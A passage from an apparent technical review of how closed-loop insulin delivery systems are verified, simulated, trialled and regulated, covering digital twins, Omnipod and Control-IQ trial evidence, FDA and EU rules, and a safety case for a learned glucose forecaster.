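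Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, verified a complete but simple closed loop. Their controller switches between preset basal rates as glucose crosses fixed thresholds. Using reachability analysis, which calculates a region containing every path the model can take from a given range of starting states, they showed that glucose stayed within a safe range through a 12-hour night. To make the calculation feasible, they simplified a standard physiological model and replaced some of its terms with close approximations. The result applies only to that model and controller, and does not cover a failed sensor or a person whose body responds differently from the model.

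Researchers can also verify part of a learned system. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) describes a check of whether more insulin always lowered a network's forecast across whole ranges of inputs. Networks trained in the usual way forecast accurately but broke this rule. The team also trained networks that obeyed the rule and were nearly as accurate. If a network passes the check, its forecast never rises with insulin within the range checked, but the predicted drop can still be too large or too small.

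## Testing with simulators, digital twins and clinical trials

A proof about a controller applies only to the model of the body used in the proof. To learn how the controller affects real glucose, developers usually test it on recorded data and in simulation before testing it in people.

| Test | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | How accurate forecasts are under the treatment people actually had | Cannot show the effect of a different dose |
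| Simulation | The result of any dose or fault, however dangerous | Leaves out whatever the simulator leaves out |
| Supervised trial | Whether the system works in people | Staff step in before serious harm |
| Randomised trial at home | The average benefit over another treatment | Too small to measure rare harms |
| Field data | Results in thousands of users over years | No fair comparison group, and some users are missing |

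### Why replay cannot test a new dose

In a replay, developers run software on old records as if the readings were arriving live. This is a fair test of a forecaster or an alarm under usual treatment. A controller is harder to test this way because its doses should change the later readings, which are already fixed in the record.

Suppose a person took 1 unit of insulin at 14:00 and had a glucose of 90 mg/dL at 18:00. A new controller, tested by replaying that record, calls for 2 units at 14:00. The replay still shows 90 mg/dL at 18:00, because that was the result of 1 unit. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, the second unit would have lowered glucose by about another 40 mg/dL by then, to 50 mg/dL. The controller's later decisions are wrong too, because from 14:05 onwards it receives readings from a day when the person took less insulin.

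Researchers can subtract the estimated effect of the extra insulin from the record, but this turns the replay into a simple simulation whose result depends on the estimate. Glucose at 18:00 would be 66 mg/dL if the true correction factor were 30, and 33 mg/dL if it were 70.

### The UVA/Padova simulator

Simulation allows tests that would be unethical or impractical in people. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, communication failures and unannounced meals as examples.

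The best-known simulator comes from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) reports that in 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms. In practice it replaced animal tests, as *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* notes, but not trials in people.

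The simulator has 300 virtual people, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. They all share one set of equations, which model how food moves through the stomach and gut, how insulin passes from under the skin into the blood, and how glucose moves between the blood, the liver and other tissues. Each person has a different list of numbers for these equations, which the developers drew at random from a distribution of plausible values. In 2008 they had reliable distributions only for adults without diabetes, so they kept the variation between those adults and changed some of the averages. They made the virtual children more sensitive to insulin than the adults, and the adolescents less sensitive.

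The first version underestimated hypoglycaemia, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In the 2013 version, Dalla Man and colleagues made insulin act more strongly as glucose falls. In simplified notation, the rate at which insulin-sensitive tissue takes up glucose is

uptake = (V₀ + V₁ × X × (1 + r × risk)) × G ÷ (K + G),

where X is the action of insulin, G is the glucose in the tissue, and V₀, V₁, r and K vary between virtual people. The risk term is zero when glucose is at or above the person's usual fasting level. It grows as glucose falls to 60 mg/dL and stays constant below that. The team also added the body's own defence against lows, the release of glucagon.

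The researchers checked the stronger insulin effect using data from an experiment that lowered the glucose of 32 people with type 1 diabetes to 50 mg/dL under controlled conditions. They fitted a simpler model with the same risk term to the readings above 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, which they had expected because the simpler model did not include the body's defences against low glucose. This is weak support, since a model that exaggerated the effect of insulin would also have predicted too low.

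The 2013 version of the UVA/Padova simulator was valid only for a single meal. Its virtual people had the same insulin sensitivity all day, so a given meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the simulator to a whole day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* by adding changes in insulin sensitivity and the early-morning rise in glucose. They report that the new version reproduces the variation within a day seen in clinical data.

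*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator does not model the effect of physical activity on glucose, and uses another simulator that does. The second simulator has 99 virtual patients based on data from only 20 real ones.

The simulated population also lacks unusual people. For the 2013 version, the developers discarded any virtual person whose combination of values was beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average. This removes impossible bodies, but it may also remove rare real ones, in whom a controller might do the most harm. The remaining virtual people have well-chosen pump settings, because the developers calculated each carbohydrate ratio by finding the best dose for a 50 g meal, whereas real users' settings are often out of date. Researchers can add wrong settings, missed meals and other mistakes to the simulation,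 but only those they think of.

### How a digital twin is fitted

The simulator's virtual people resemble a population, while a digital twin should resemble one person. The usual way to build a twin from a physiological model is to:

1. choose which parameters to personalise and leave the others at standard values;
2. run the model with the insulin and meals the person recorded;
3. compare the simulated glucose with the sensor readings;
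4. adjust the parameters and repeat until the error stops falling;
5. test the twin on days that played no part in the fitting.

The first step matters because a week or so of records cannot pin down every parameter. Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues chose theirs with Sobol sensitivity analysis, which varies all the parameters and measures how much each one contributes to the variation in simulated glucose:

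sensitivity = variance due to one parameter ÷ total variance.

If the total variance is 1,000 and the insulin clearance rate alone accounts for 300, the sensitivity for that rate is 0.3. Parameters that control how insulin enters and leaves the blood had a strong influence across participants in the study.

A twin can match the past and still mispredict a new treatment, because a fixed dosing rule makes the effects of food and insulin hard to separate. Suppose a person always takes 1 unit per 10 g of carbohydrate. In twin A, each gram raises glucose by 5 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 50, while in twin B the figures are 4 and 40. Food and insulin eventually cancel out in both twins. If a new controller gives 1 extra unit when glucose is steady at 115 mg/dL, glucose falls to 65 in twin A and 75 in twin B, so only twin A predicts a low.

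The timing of the rise and fall after a meal can help tell the two apart, but errors in meal records can make them harder to distinguish. Testing the twins on later days does not solve the problem if the person still doses by the same rule. A better test is to change the treatment and see whether the twin predicts the result.

### The Omnipod 5 clearance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, the FDA cleared an update to the Omnipod 5 algorithm (K251779) without a new clinical trial. The update let users set a glucose target of 100 mg/dL, down from a minimum of 110. The agency's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *Omnipod 5 algorithm* (2025), describes the evidence used instead of a trial, which was a simulation with digital twins and a statistical extrapolation from existing users.

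Insulet built 125 digital twins of people with type 1 diabetes aged 2 to 70, using data from the original Omnipod 5 trial and other sources. It ran each twin through 72 scenarios of 12 hours each, all with the new target. The scenarios combined three levels of insulin therapy (about right, too strong and too weak), four starting glucose levels from 70 to 250 mg/dL, three meal sizes (including no meal), and a delay of 15 or 30 minutes before the simulated person treated a low. The 9,000 runs covered about 12 years of simulated time. None of the listed settings involves exercise, illness or a faulty sensor.

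Insulet also checked that the twins responded correctly to missed insulin, large doses during fasting and meals without insulin, similar to the insulin-response tests described earlier. In the most informative check, the company calibrated the twins with data from people using glucose targets of 110 and 120 mg/dL, then compared the predicted effect of raising the target to 130 mg/dL with real data.

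| Change when the target rises from 110 to 130 mg/dL | Twins | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | −5.9 points | −5.6 points |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | +6.5 points | +6.0 points |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | −0.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Insulin per day | −4.0 units | −4.0 units |

The agreement is good, and it is a proper test of the twins because Insulet had not used the results at 130 mg/dL to calibrate them. But the company then used the twins to predict the effect of a target lower than any in the data, and lows are more likely at a lower target. The twins slightly overestimated the effect of the target on lows, which is reassuring, because if they do the same below 110 mg/dL, they will overestimate the added risk.

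For the second kind of evidence, Insulet fitted a regression model to records from 32,332 people who had used targets of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL for an average of 568 days. That is about 50,000 person-years of use, none of it at 100 mg/dL. The model estimated how results changed with the target and extended the pattern to 100. (The FDA's summary gives this number of users only for the regression. It does not give the number whose data Insulet used to check the twins.)

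Extrapolation is risky for lows because their frequency can rise faster and faster as the target falls. Suppose overnight glucose is normally distributed around the target with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL. The share of time below 70 is then 0.1% at a target of 130, 0.6% at 120 and 2.3% at 110. A straight line fitted to those values gives 3.2% at 100, but the actual share under this distribution is 6.7%. Insulet's model may have included such a curve, since a "linear" regression can contain curved terms, but the summary does not give its equation.

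Users also choose their own targets. Someone who often goes low may choose 130 for that reason, which would make a high target look less protective than it is. A regression that uses data from before and after people change their target can reduce this bias, but it can't remove it if they change other habits at the same time.

FDA (2025) includes Insulet's conclusion that the simulated results met the criteria for non-inferiority, meaning they were no worse than the comparison by more than a set margin. The comparison was between digital twins with a glucose target of 100 mg/dL and real users with a target of 110, so it cannot separate the effect of the target from any general difference between twins and people. Predicted time below 70 mg/dL was 1.8%, compared with 1.5% in real users, and predicted time below 54 was 0.5%, compared with 0.3%. In children, predicted time below 70 was 2.4%,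 compared with 1.9% in real users. All of these figures are within the recommended limits.

### A later trial of the same target

STRIVE, a randomised trial of Insulet's next algorithm, Omnipod 6, provides a rough check on those predictions. In the trial, 132 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes used Omnipod 6 with a target of 100 mg/dL and Omnipod 5 with a target of 110 mg/dL for four weeks each, in random order. The results in the last column are from the FDA summary of the trial.

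| Change when the target falls from 110 to 100 mg/dL | Twins | Regression | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | +2.5 points | +2.9 points | +2.9 points |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | +0.3 points | +0.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | +0.2 points | Not given | +0.04 points |

The predictions were largely accurate, but this does not show that the twins simulated Omnipod 5 correctly. The new algorithm also changes how the system sets its baseline insulin rate, to account for how often the user gives boluses. A quarter of the participants had type 2 diabetes, whereas all the twins had type 1.

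The trial's safety margins were loose. They allowed time below 70 mg/dL to rise by up to 3 percentage points, which would have taken it from the 1.66% measured on Omnipod 5 to 4.7%, above the recommended limit of 4%. The actual increase was far smaller, with a 95% upper limit of 0.56 points, so the loose margin did not affect the outcome.

The analysis also capped values for time below 70 mg/dL and time below 54 mg/dL at the 90th percentile. This stops a few people from dominating the average, but it understates low glucose for the roughly one tenth of participants who had the most of it.

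FDA (2026) cleared Omnipod 6 on 29 June, and the company's summary reports no severe lows or ketoacidosis in the trial.

### From the hospital to the home

The first trials of a closed loop in people are usually supervised. Several groups reported promising results from such trials between 2008 and 2011, according to *Diabetes Technology*. In two of them, staff typed the sensor readings into the controller and the insulin commands into the pump by hand. The first randomised crossover trial of a fully connected system followed in 2012. It included 38 people at three centres and still used a laptop wired to the sensor. Supervision makes an early trial safe but hides some of the system's failures, because staff treat low glucose before it becomes severe.

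The best-known home trial is DCLP3, the six-month study of Control-IQ that Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues reported in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). Many of the records used to test forecasters in earlier sections come from this trial. It enrolled 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven US university centres, according to ACP's *Closed-loop system offers better control than pump with sensor, six-month trial finds* (2019). The researchers randomly assigned 112 to Control-IQ and 56 to an ordinary pump with a CGM, and everyone completed the trial.

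*New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the control group. Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) reports that people on the closed loop spent 2.6 fewer hours a day with high glucose and 13 fewer minutes a day with low glucose than the control group. Neither group had severe hypoglycemia, and one person on the closed loop had ketoacidosis.

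The benefit for time in range is well established. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven randomised trials and found an average gain of 11.75 percentage points (95% interval 9.5 to 14). The evidence on lows is weaker. During the day, time below 70 mg/dL fell by 0.22 percentage points, which could be due to chance. 2 Minute Medicine points out that the control group's pumps in the six-month trial could not suspend insulin in response to a predicted low. That feature alone might have produced some of the 13-minute improvement.

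### What a trial without severe lows can rule out

If severe lows happen independently at a rate of r per person-year, the chance of seeing none in n person-years is e^(−rn). Any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with a trial that saw none. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 3, so the 95% upper limit is

r = 3 ÷ n.

The 112 people on Control-IQ contributed 56 person-years, so the upper limit on the rate of severe lows is 3 ÷ 56 per person-year, or 5.4 per 100 person-years. The trial therefore could not rule out 5,000 severe lows a year among 100,000 similar users.

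At the rate McGill and colleagues cite for type 1 diabetes, those 112 people would have had at least 20 events and the control group about ten. Neither group had any, so the closed loop should not be credited with preventing them. The volunteers were probably at much lower risk than people with type 1 diabetes in general.

| System and participants | Person-years on the system | Severe lows | 95% upper limit per 100 person-years |
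|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ, ages 14 to 71 | 56 | 0 | 5 |
| Omnipod 6 in STRIVE, ages 2 to 70 | 20 to 25 | 0 | 12 to 15 |
| Control-IQ, ages 2 to 6 | 17 | 2 | 37 |

The Omnipod 6 figure includes an extra phase of four to six weeks in which participants aimed for no more than three boluses a day. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* describes the trial in the last row, which followed 102 young children for 13 weeks. The control group had one severe low and was half the size of the closed-loop group, so both groups had the same rate, about 12 per 100 person-years. With so few events, the true rates could still be very different.

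Showing that severe lows occur less than once per 1,000 person-years would take 3,000 person-years without any, or 6,000 people using the system for six months. If a closed loop halves the rate from 2 to 1 per 100 person-years, a trial would need about 2,350 person-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation.

Simulated years cannot make up the shortfall, because the 12 years in the Omnipod 5 simulation contain only the kinds of failure that Insulet programmed. Running the simulation for longer would not show how often other kinds occur.

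### Field studies and the people they leave out

Field studies can include many more people than clinical trials. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, Breton and Kovatchev (2021) analysed uploaded data from 9,451 people and found that the system was in automatic mode a median of 94% of the time, with no significant change over the year.

The study included only people who had uploaded their data and had more than 12 months of sensor readings after starting Control-IQ. It therefore excluded anyone who gave up the system within a year, whether because of cost, alarms or a bad experience. Suppose 1,000 people start a system and 200 stop after spending 55% of their time in range. If the other 800 average 74%, a study like this would report 74%, but the average for everyone who started is about 70%. The 94% figure is subject to the same bias, because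 people who often switched the automation off were probably more likely to leave.

Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate a system's benefit. People often start a new system when they have decided to pay more attention to their diabetes, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The randomised trials help account for this because their control groups also received new attention. A gain in time in range is more convincing when it appears in both trials and field data than when it appears in only one.

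Severe lows are also hard to count from uploaded records, because a sensor trace can show a reading of 45 mg/dL but not whether the person treated it alone or needed an ambulance. To measure severe events, researchers have to contact users or link the records to hospital data, including for people who have stopped uploading. Some hazards appear only in real-world use, such as the fault behind the 2025 Libre 3 recall.

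### What the trials leave unknown about the forecaster

The Control-IQ trials show that the whole system works better on average than an ordinary pump with a CGM. They don't show how much the 30-minute forecast contributes, because the dosing rules and users' meal entries also affect the results. A system with a mediocre forecaster and good dose limits could do as well as one with a good forecaster and poor limits.

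A successful trial of a pump with one forecaster is weak evidence that the pump will be safe with another. The dose limits may have worked in the trial because the old forecaster's errors were small or tended to be in a safe direction. A new forecaster may have a lower average error but predict that insulin raises glucose, as some accurate models do. The earlier trial would not show whether the dose limits protect patients from that fault.

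STRIVE has the same limitation. Both algorithms forecast 60 minutes ahead, but the trial changed the target and the baseline rate together, and its published results do not include forecast error. To isolate a forecaster's effect, researchers would have to give the same people the same pump, target and dose limits, and change only the forecasting software. They could also have the device save every forecast with the planned insulin, then check the forecasts for which the pump delivered that insulin. That would measure accuracy in use, but not the effect of the doses the controller rejected.

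### A standard for fully closed loops

In October 2026, Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes charity formerly called JDRF, published a framework for judging fully closed-loop systems. As Bellini summarises it, the framework judges every system by the same outcomes and does not prescribe any technology. Time below 54 mg/dL must be under 1%, and a system's class depends on time in tight range (70 to 140 mg/dL).

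| Class | Time from 70 to 140 mg/dL | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 50% | None |
| 2 | More than 70% | None |
| 1 | More than 90% | None |
| 1a | More than 90% | No time below 54 mg/dL in a 30-minute exercise test |

The Class 3 threshold is roughly equivalent to spending 70% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL. MiniMed Vivera might come close to it, having averaged 73.8% without meal announcements in its small first trial. In STRIVE, participants with type 1 diabetes aged 14 and over spent 54% of the time in tight range with Omnipod 6 and 47% with Omnipod 5, according to Hospital Management. Omnipod 6 is a hybrid system, so it would need to reach that level without meal announcements to qualify. Both results are far below Class 1.

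The framework gives equal weight to how people feel. Trials must enrol representative groups and use validated questionnaires. Participants who start with high diabetes distress or a poor quality of life must improve meaningfully, and those already doing well must not get worse. This makes it harder for a developer to qualify with a trial of unusually committed people on low-carbohydrate diets.

The exercise test is fairly easy because participants start in tight range and have eaten no carbohydrate for two hours, which limits the insulin still acting. Users also take brisk walks an hour after a large meal dose, which would be harder for a controller. The limit on time below 54 mg/dL allows an average of about 14 minutes a day, so a trial could meet it even if a few participants had long or severe lows.

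## What regulators require and what a safety case must show

Neither US nor EU law sets a maximum error for a glucose forecast used to dose insulin. Regulators judge the controller as a whole, mainly by its results in people and by how the manufacturer has dealt with known hazards. A forecasting model could get the effect of insulin wrong without breaking any numerical limit, so the manufacturer has to find that fault in its own tests. The manufacturer can organise those tests around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

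### Sensor, pump and controller

The FDA regulates the three parts of a closed loop separately. MedTech Dive gives the dates when the agency authorised the first device of each type.

| Part | FDA's name for it | US regulation | First device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Integrated continuous glucose monitor (iCGM) | 21 CFR 862.1355 | Dexcom G6, March 2018 |
| Pump | Alternate controller enabled (ACE) pump | 21 CFR 880.5730 | A Tandem pump, February 2019 |
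| Controller | Interoperable automated glycemic controller | 21 CFR 862.1356 | Control-IQ, December 2019 |

Before this, the FDA had approved only one hybrid closed loop, the MiniMed 670G, which it reviewed as a single product. Under the new scheme, a company can make one part and connect it to other companies' parts.

A new type of device automatically falls into class III, the highest-risk class, unless the FDA decides otherwise. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) explains that the agency put controllers in class II at Tandem's request and attached conditions called special controls. Later controllers can use the quicker 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

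The FDA can judge controllers equivalent even when they work quite differently. In August 2025 it cleared SmartGuard, the algorithm in the MiniMed 780G, as equivalent to Control-IQ. SmartGuard calculates automatic corrections every five minutes, with a target of 120 mg/dL, while Control-IQ gives them at most once an hour, with a target of 110 mg/dL. SmartGuard adjusts basal insulin using current glucose and its trend, whereas Control-IQ uses current and predicted glucose, so a limit on forecast error would be hard to apply to both.

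### The special controls

The controller rule requires clinical data that represent the people who will use the device and the situations they will use it in. For the original Omnipod 5, Insulet first studied 36 people for two weeks, according to the FDA. Sixteen of them spent the first two days under supervision in a hotel or rented house. The main study followed 240 people for 13 weeks. Time in range rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children aged 6 to 13 and from 64.7% to 73.9% in older participants.

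The main study had three severe lows and one case of ketoacidosis. The FDA's summary does not attribute the lows to automated delivery. They occurred over about 60 person-years, a rate of 5 per 100 person-years, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 15. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the system changed that rate.

A manufacturer also needs data for each type of insulin, or a clinical reason for not having them. To add the faster insulin Lyumjev to Control-IQ+, Tandem followed 179 people for 13 weeks and compared their rates of severe lows and ketoacidosis with those in a patient registry, according to the FDA. The participants had lower rates, but they were experienced Control-IQ users and were probably at lower risk from the start.

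The other main requirements are:

- **Connected devices.** The manufacturer has to specify how well a sensor and pump must perform before the controller can use them.
- **Communication failures.** Treatment must stay safe when a connection drops or returns, and when incoming data are outside the specified bounds. Tests must include faults that occur during the interruption, such as a blocked pump.
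- **Logging.** The controller has to record its commands, malfunctions, alarms and connection problems, along with users' responses to alarms.
- **User information.** The label has to name the compatible insulins and devices and give the rates of severe lows and ketoacidosis in the clinical study. It must rule out use in children unless evidence shows that they can use the device safely.

The manufacturer must also show that it has controlled every identified hazard and tested each control in the final design. If the FDA considers it necessary, the manufacturer has to collect data after release to look for rare harms.

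The rule doesn't mention forecasts. By contrast, FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets numerical limits for sensors. For readings below 70 mg/dL, for example, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of blood glucose.

Regulators have reasons not to add a similar limit for forecasts. Researchers define "60-minute RMSE" in different ways, and in the simulation by Lee and colleagues, the forecaster with the lower 30-minute error led to worse doses. But the rule also doesn't require manufacturers to publish forecast error, so patients and researchers usually can't compare the forecasters in commercial systems.

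An authorised controller can still calculate the wrong dose. When the FDA authorised Control-IQ, it warned that incorrect calculations and delayed insulin delivery could occur, as quoted by MobiHealthNews.

### When the sensor specification changes

A sensor change can require a new review of the controller even if the dosing software stays the same. In submission K232741, Insulet asked to widen the sensor specification for Omnipod 5. The new specification allowed sensors with periods of up to 12 hours of "adjunctive use", during which users should not base treatment on the sensor reading alone.

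The controller would still use the readings during those hours, so Insulet had to show that the extra error was acceptable. According to the FDA, Insulet tested digital twins from the original Omnipod 5 trial in 6,480 scenarios each. The scenarios combined different glucose targets, meals and insulin needs with different amounts of sensor delay, constant error and random noise. Each scenario lasted 12 hours, for a total of almost nine simulated years per twin.

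Insulet compared low glucose, high glucose and time in range under the old and new specifications. The FDA found the results adequate, but its summary does not give them. The method is suitable for errors that the company knew how to simulate, but it would not reveal a new kind of fault, such as the one behind the 2025 Libre 3 recall.

The developer of a learned forecaster should repeat such a test with the whole forecasting model in the loop, especially if the training data came from a steadier sensor.

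### FDA guidance in December 2026

FDA guidance is advice, and a manufacturer can use another method if it satisfies the law. Three documents matter most here.

FDA's final guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), covers devices that automatically adjust treatment using a measurement from the body. It gives recommendations on design, laboratory and animal testing, and labelling. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the final version added examples of devices and risks.

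The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The draft recommends managing safety over the product's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, which means the agency will publish it if resources allow. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

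The third document, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes and gets the FDA's agreement in advance. The agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. A separate draft from August 2024 covers medical devices more generally.

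### Retraining a forecaster under a change control plan

Suppose a developer wants to retrain a forecaster every three months on new users' records. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what the plan should contain: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For this forecaster, the plan might work as follows:

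1. The developer may change the model's learned weights, but not its inputs, its 60-minute horizon or its intended users.
2. Each new version must pass fixed tests on people whose records played no part in training.
3. The tests cover errors before lows, the response to larger doses and simulated time below 70 mg/dL, as well as average error.
4. If a version fails any test, the developer keeps the old one. If problems appear after release, it restores the old one.

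If a change follows the plan, the developer does not need a new 510(k). According to the FDA's letter for Control-IQ+, a departure from the plan does need one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for this decision (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Extending the forecaster to young children or to people who don't announce meals would change its intended use and almost certainly need a new submission.

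Repeated retraining gives unsafe versions more chances to pass the tests by luck than a single review does. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 passes is 46%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or use fresh test data.

Small losses can also add up. If each version is allowed to raise time below 70 mg/dL by 0.3 percentage points over the previous one, five updates could add 1.5 points. It is safer to compare every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

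A plan that tests only forecast accuracy could also miss the problem described earlier, in which a retrained forecaster learns to include the effect of the controller's corrections in its forecasts.

### Plans for cleared insulin controllers

Several cleared controllers have change control plans, but the plans that the FDA has described do not let the manufacturer retrain a forecaster.

| Controller and clearance | Plan | What it covers |
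|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ+, May 2025 | Yes | Label changes when a compatible pump is cleared for another insulin |
| SmartGuard, August 2025 | Yes | Adding sensors and pumps, and retesting existing ones after changes |
| DBLG2 (Diabeloop), December 2025 | Yes | Not stated in the database record |
| Control-IQ+, April 2026 | No | Not applicable |

The SmartGuard plan is the most detailed. A new sensor first has to meet minimum specifications. Medtronic then runs virtual trials, adds the sensor to the software and tests the combined system against limits set in advance. The FDA later cleared a wider version of the plan that covers type 2 diabetes and two faster insulins, with no change to the algorithm.

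The third-party record *K251152 DBLG2* labels Diabeloop's plan "AI/SaMD" (software as a medical device). The site may use this label for such plans in general, so it does not show that Diabeloop is allowed to retrain a learned model. The FDA record for the April 2026 version of Control-IQ+ shows no plan authorised with that submission.

### European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, lists closed-loop systems as an example of class III devices, the highest-risk class. The United States puts controllers in class II. In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the system before the manufacturer can sell it with a CE mark. Older class III devices that meet certain conditions can stay on the market under earlier certificates until 31 December 2027.

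The regulation requires clinical evidence, risk management and a plan for monitoring the device after release. For class III devices, the manufacturer must update its safety report at least once a year. The manufacturer normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously deteriorated, and two days for a serious public health threat.

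The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is used in a product that needs a notified body's assessment, including as a safety component. This adds duties for the manufacturer, who must manage risks, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep technical records and logs, and allow human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but it requires the manufacturer to state in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. This is the closest either jurisdiction comes to a rule on forecast error. A manufacturer might still report time in range instead of forecast accuracy. Controllers that follow only rules written by engineers may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

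The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028. Under either date, the duties do not yet bind manufacturers in December 2026. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of most of these duties, so a company planning a European launch needs to check the text in force at launch.

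For systems that continue to learn, the Act has a provision similar to a change control plan. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the manufacturer specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

### What the standards contribute

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, reduces the risk and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In a closed loop, the hazard might be a forecast that is far too high. The pump then gives a correction dose while glucose is already falling, and the harm is a severe low. The manufacturer must keep revising the analysis as reports come in from users.

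IEC 62304, a standard for developing and maintaining medical software, requires more evidence for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. It also requires the developer to track each version and investigate reported faults. These records help an investigator identify which forecaster was running when someone was harmed, but they do not show that the forecaster was suitable for dosing.

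IEC 60601-1-10 applies specifically to devices that use feedback to control something in the body. It requires developers to specify what the device does when normal control fails and how the controlled value should respond to disturbances, including how far it may overshoot and how quickly it should settle. The FDA summaries for SmartGuard and Omnipod 5 list ISO 14971 but not IEC 60601-1-10, possibly because the latter covers electrical equipment and the controllers are software.

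None of the three sets an acceptable error for a glucose forecast. They show a manufacturer how to choose and defend its own limits.

### A safety case for a 60-minute forecaster

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021 as a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage the developer makes a claim and gives the evidence for it. Every claim refers to the hazards of the whole system, so a low RMSE is useful only if it reduces one of those hazards.

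The example below is a learned forecaster in a hybrid closed loop for adults with type 1 diabetes who announce their meals. When the 60-minute forecast is above 180 mg/dL, the controller gives 60% of the correction dose needed to reach 110 mg/dL. The table shows the basis for each part of the safety case in the United States.

| Part of the case | Legal duty | Published recommendation | Inference from the evidence |
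|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Name the users, insulins and connected devices | Define the model's role (AMLAS) | Exclude people who don't announce meals |
| Hazards | Trace each one to a tested control | Turn hazards into limits on the model (AMLAS) | Limit forecasts that are too high before a correction |
| Forecast error | None specific | Use separate data for verification (AMLAS) | Report error by horizon, glucose range and subgroup |
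| Changed insulin | None specific | None specific | Test the direction and size of the response |
| Interval coverage | None specific | None specific | Check it in each important situation |
| Bad inputs | Handle lost connections and out-of-bounds data | Test robustness (AMLAS) | Test believable but wrong readings |
| Independent limits | Control the risk | Plan for model errors (AMLAS) | Do not use the same forecast |
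| Closed-loop tests | Provide clinical data | Do non-clinical tests first | Change only the forecaster |
| After release | Report harm and log critical events | Monitor the model in use (AMLAS) | Save every forecast and planned dose |

The clinical data have to match the intended use. If everyone in the trial announced their meals, the safety case cannot cover people who don't.

The main hazard is an unnecessary correction. At a forecast of 180 mg/dL, the controller gives enough insulin to lower glucose by 42 mg/dL. Glucose will therefore end below 70 mg/dL if the forecast was more than 68 mg/dL too high, because it would have been below 112 mg/dL even without the correction.

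If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 33 mg/dL, which is close to the best 60-minute result in *MetaboNet-Bench*, this happens in about 2% of cases. With three such corrections a day, it would happen about once every 17 days unless something else prevented the low. Reducing that to once a year would require a standard deviation of about 22 mg/dL. No model in the benchmark came close to this at 60 minutes, so the safety case cannot rely on forecast accuracy alone.

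The error over the whole action of the insulin is larger still, though the controller has more chances to respond.

The developer should report the forecast's endpoint errors at 30 and 60 minutes, with separate results for low glucose, the hours after meals, nights and each age group. The consensus guidelines in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Improving Glycemic Control in Diabetes* (Jacobs, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2023) recommend data sheets that describe each dataset, and warn that data from tightly controlled studies may be hard to reproduce in everyday life.

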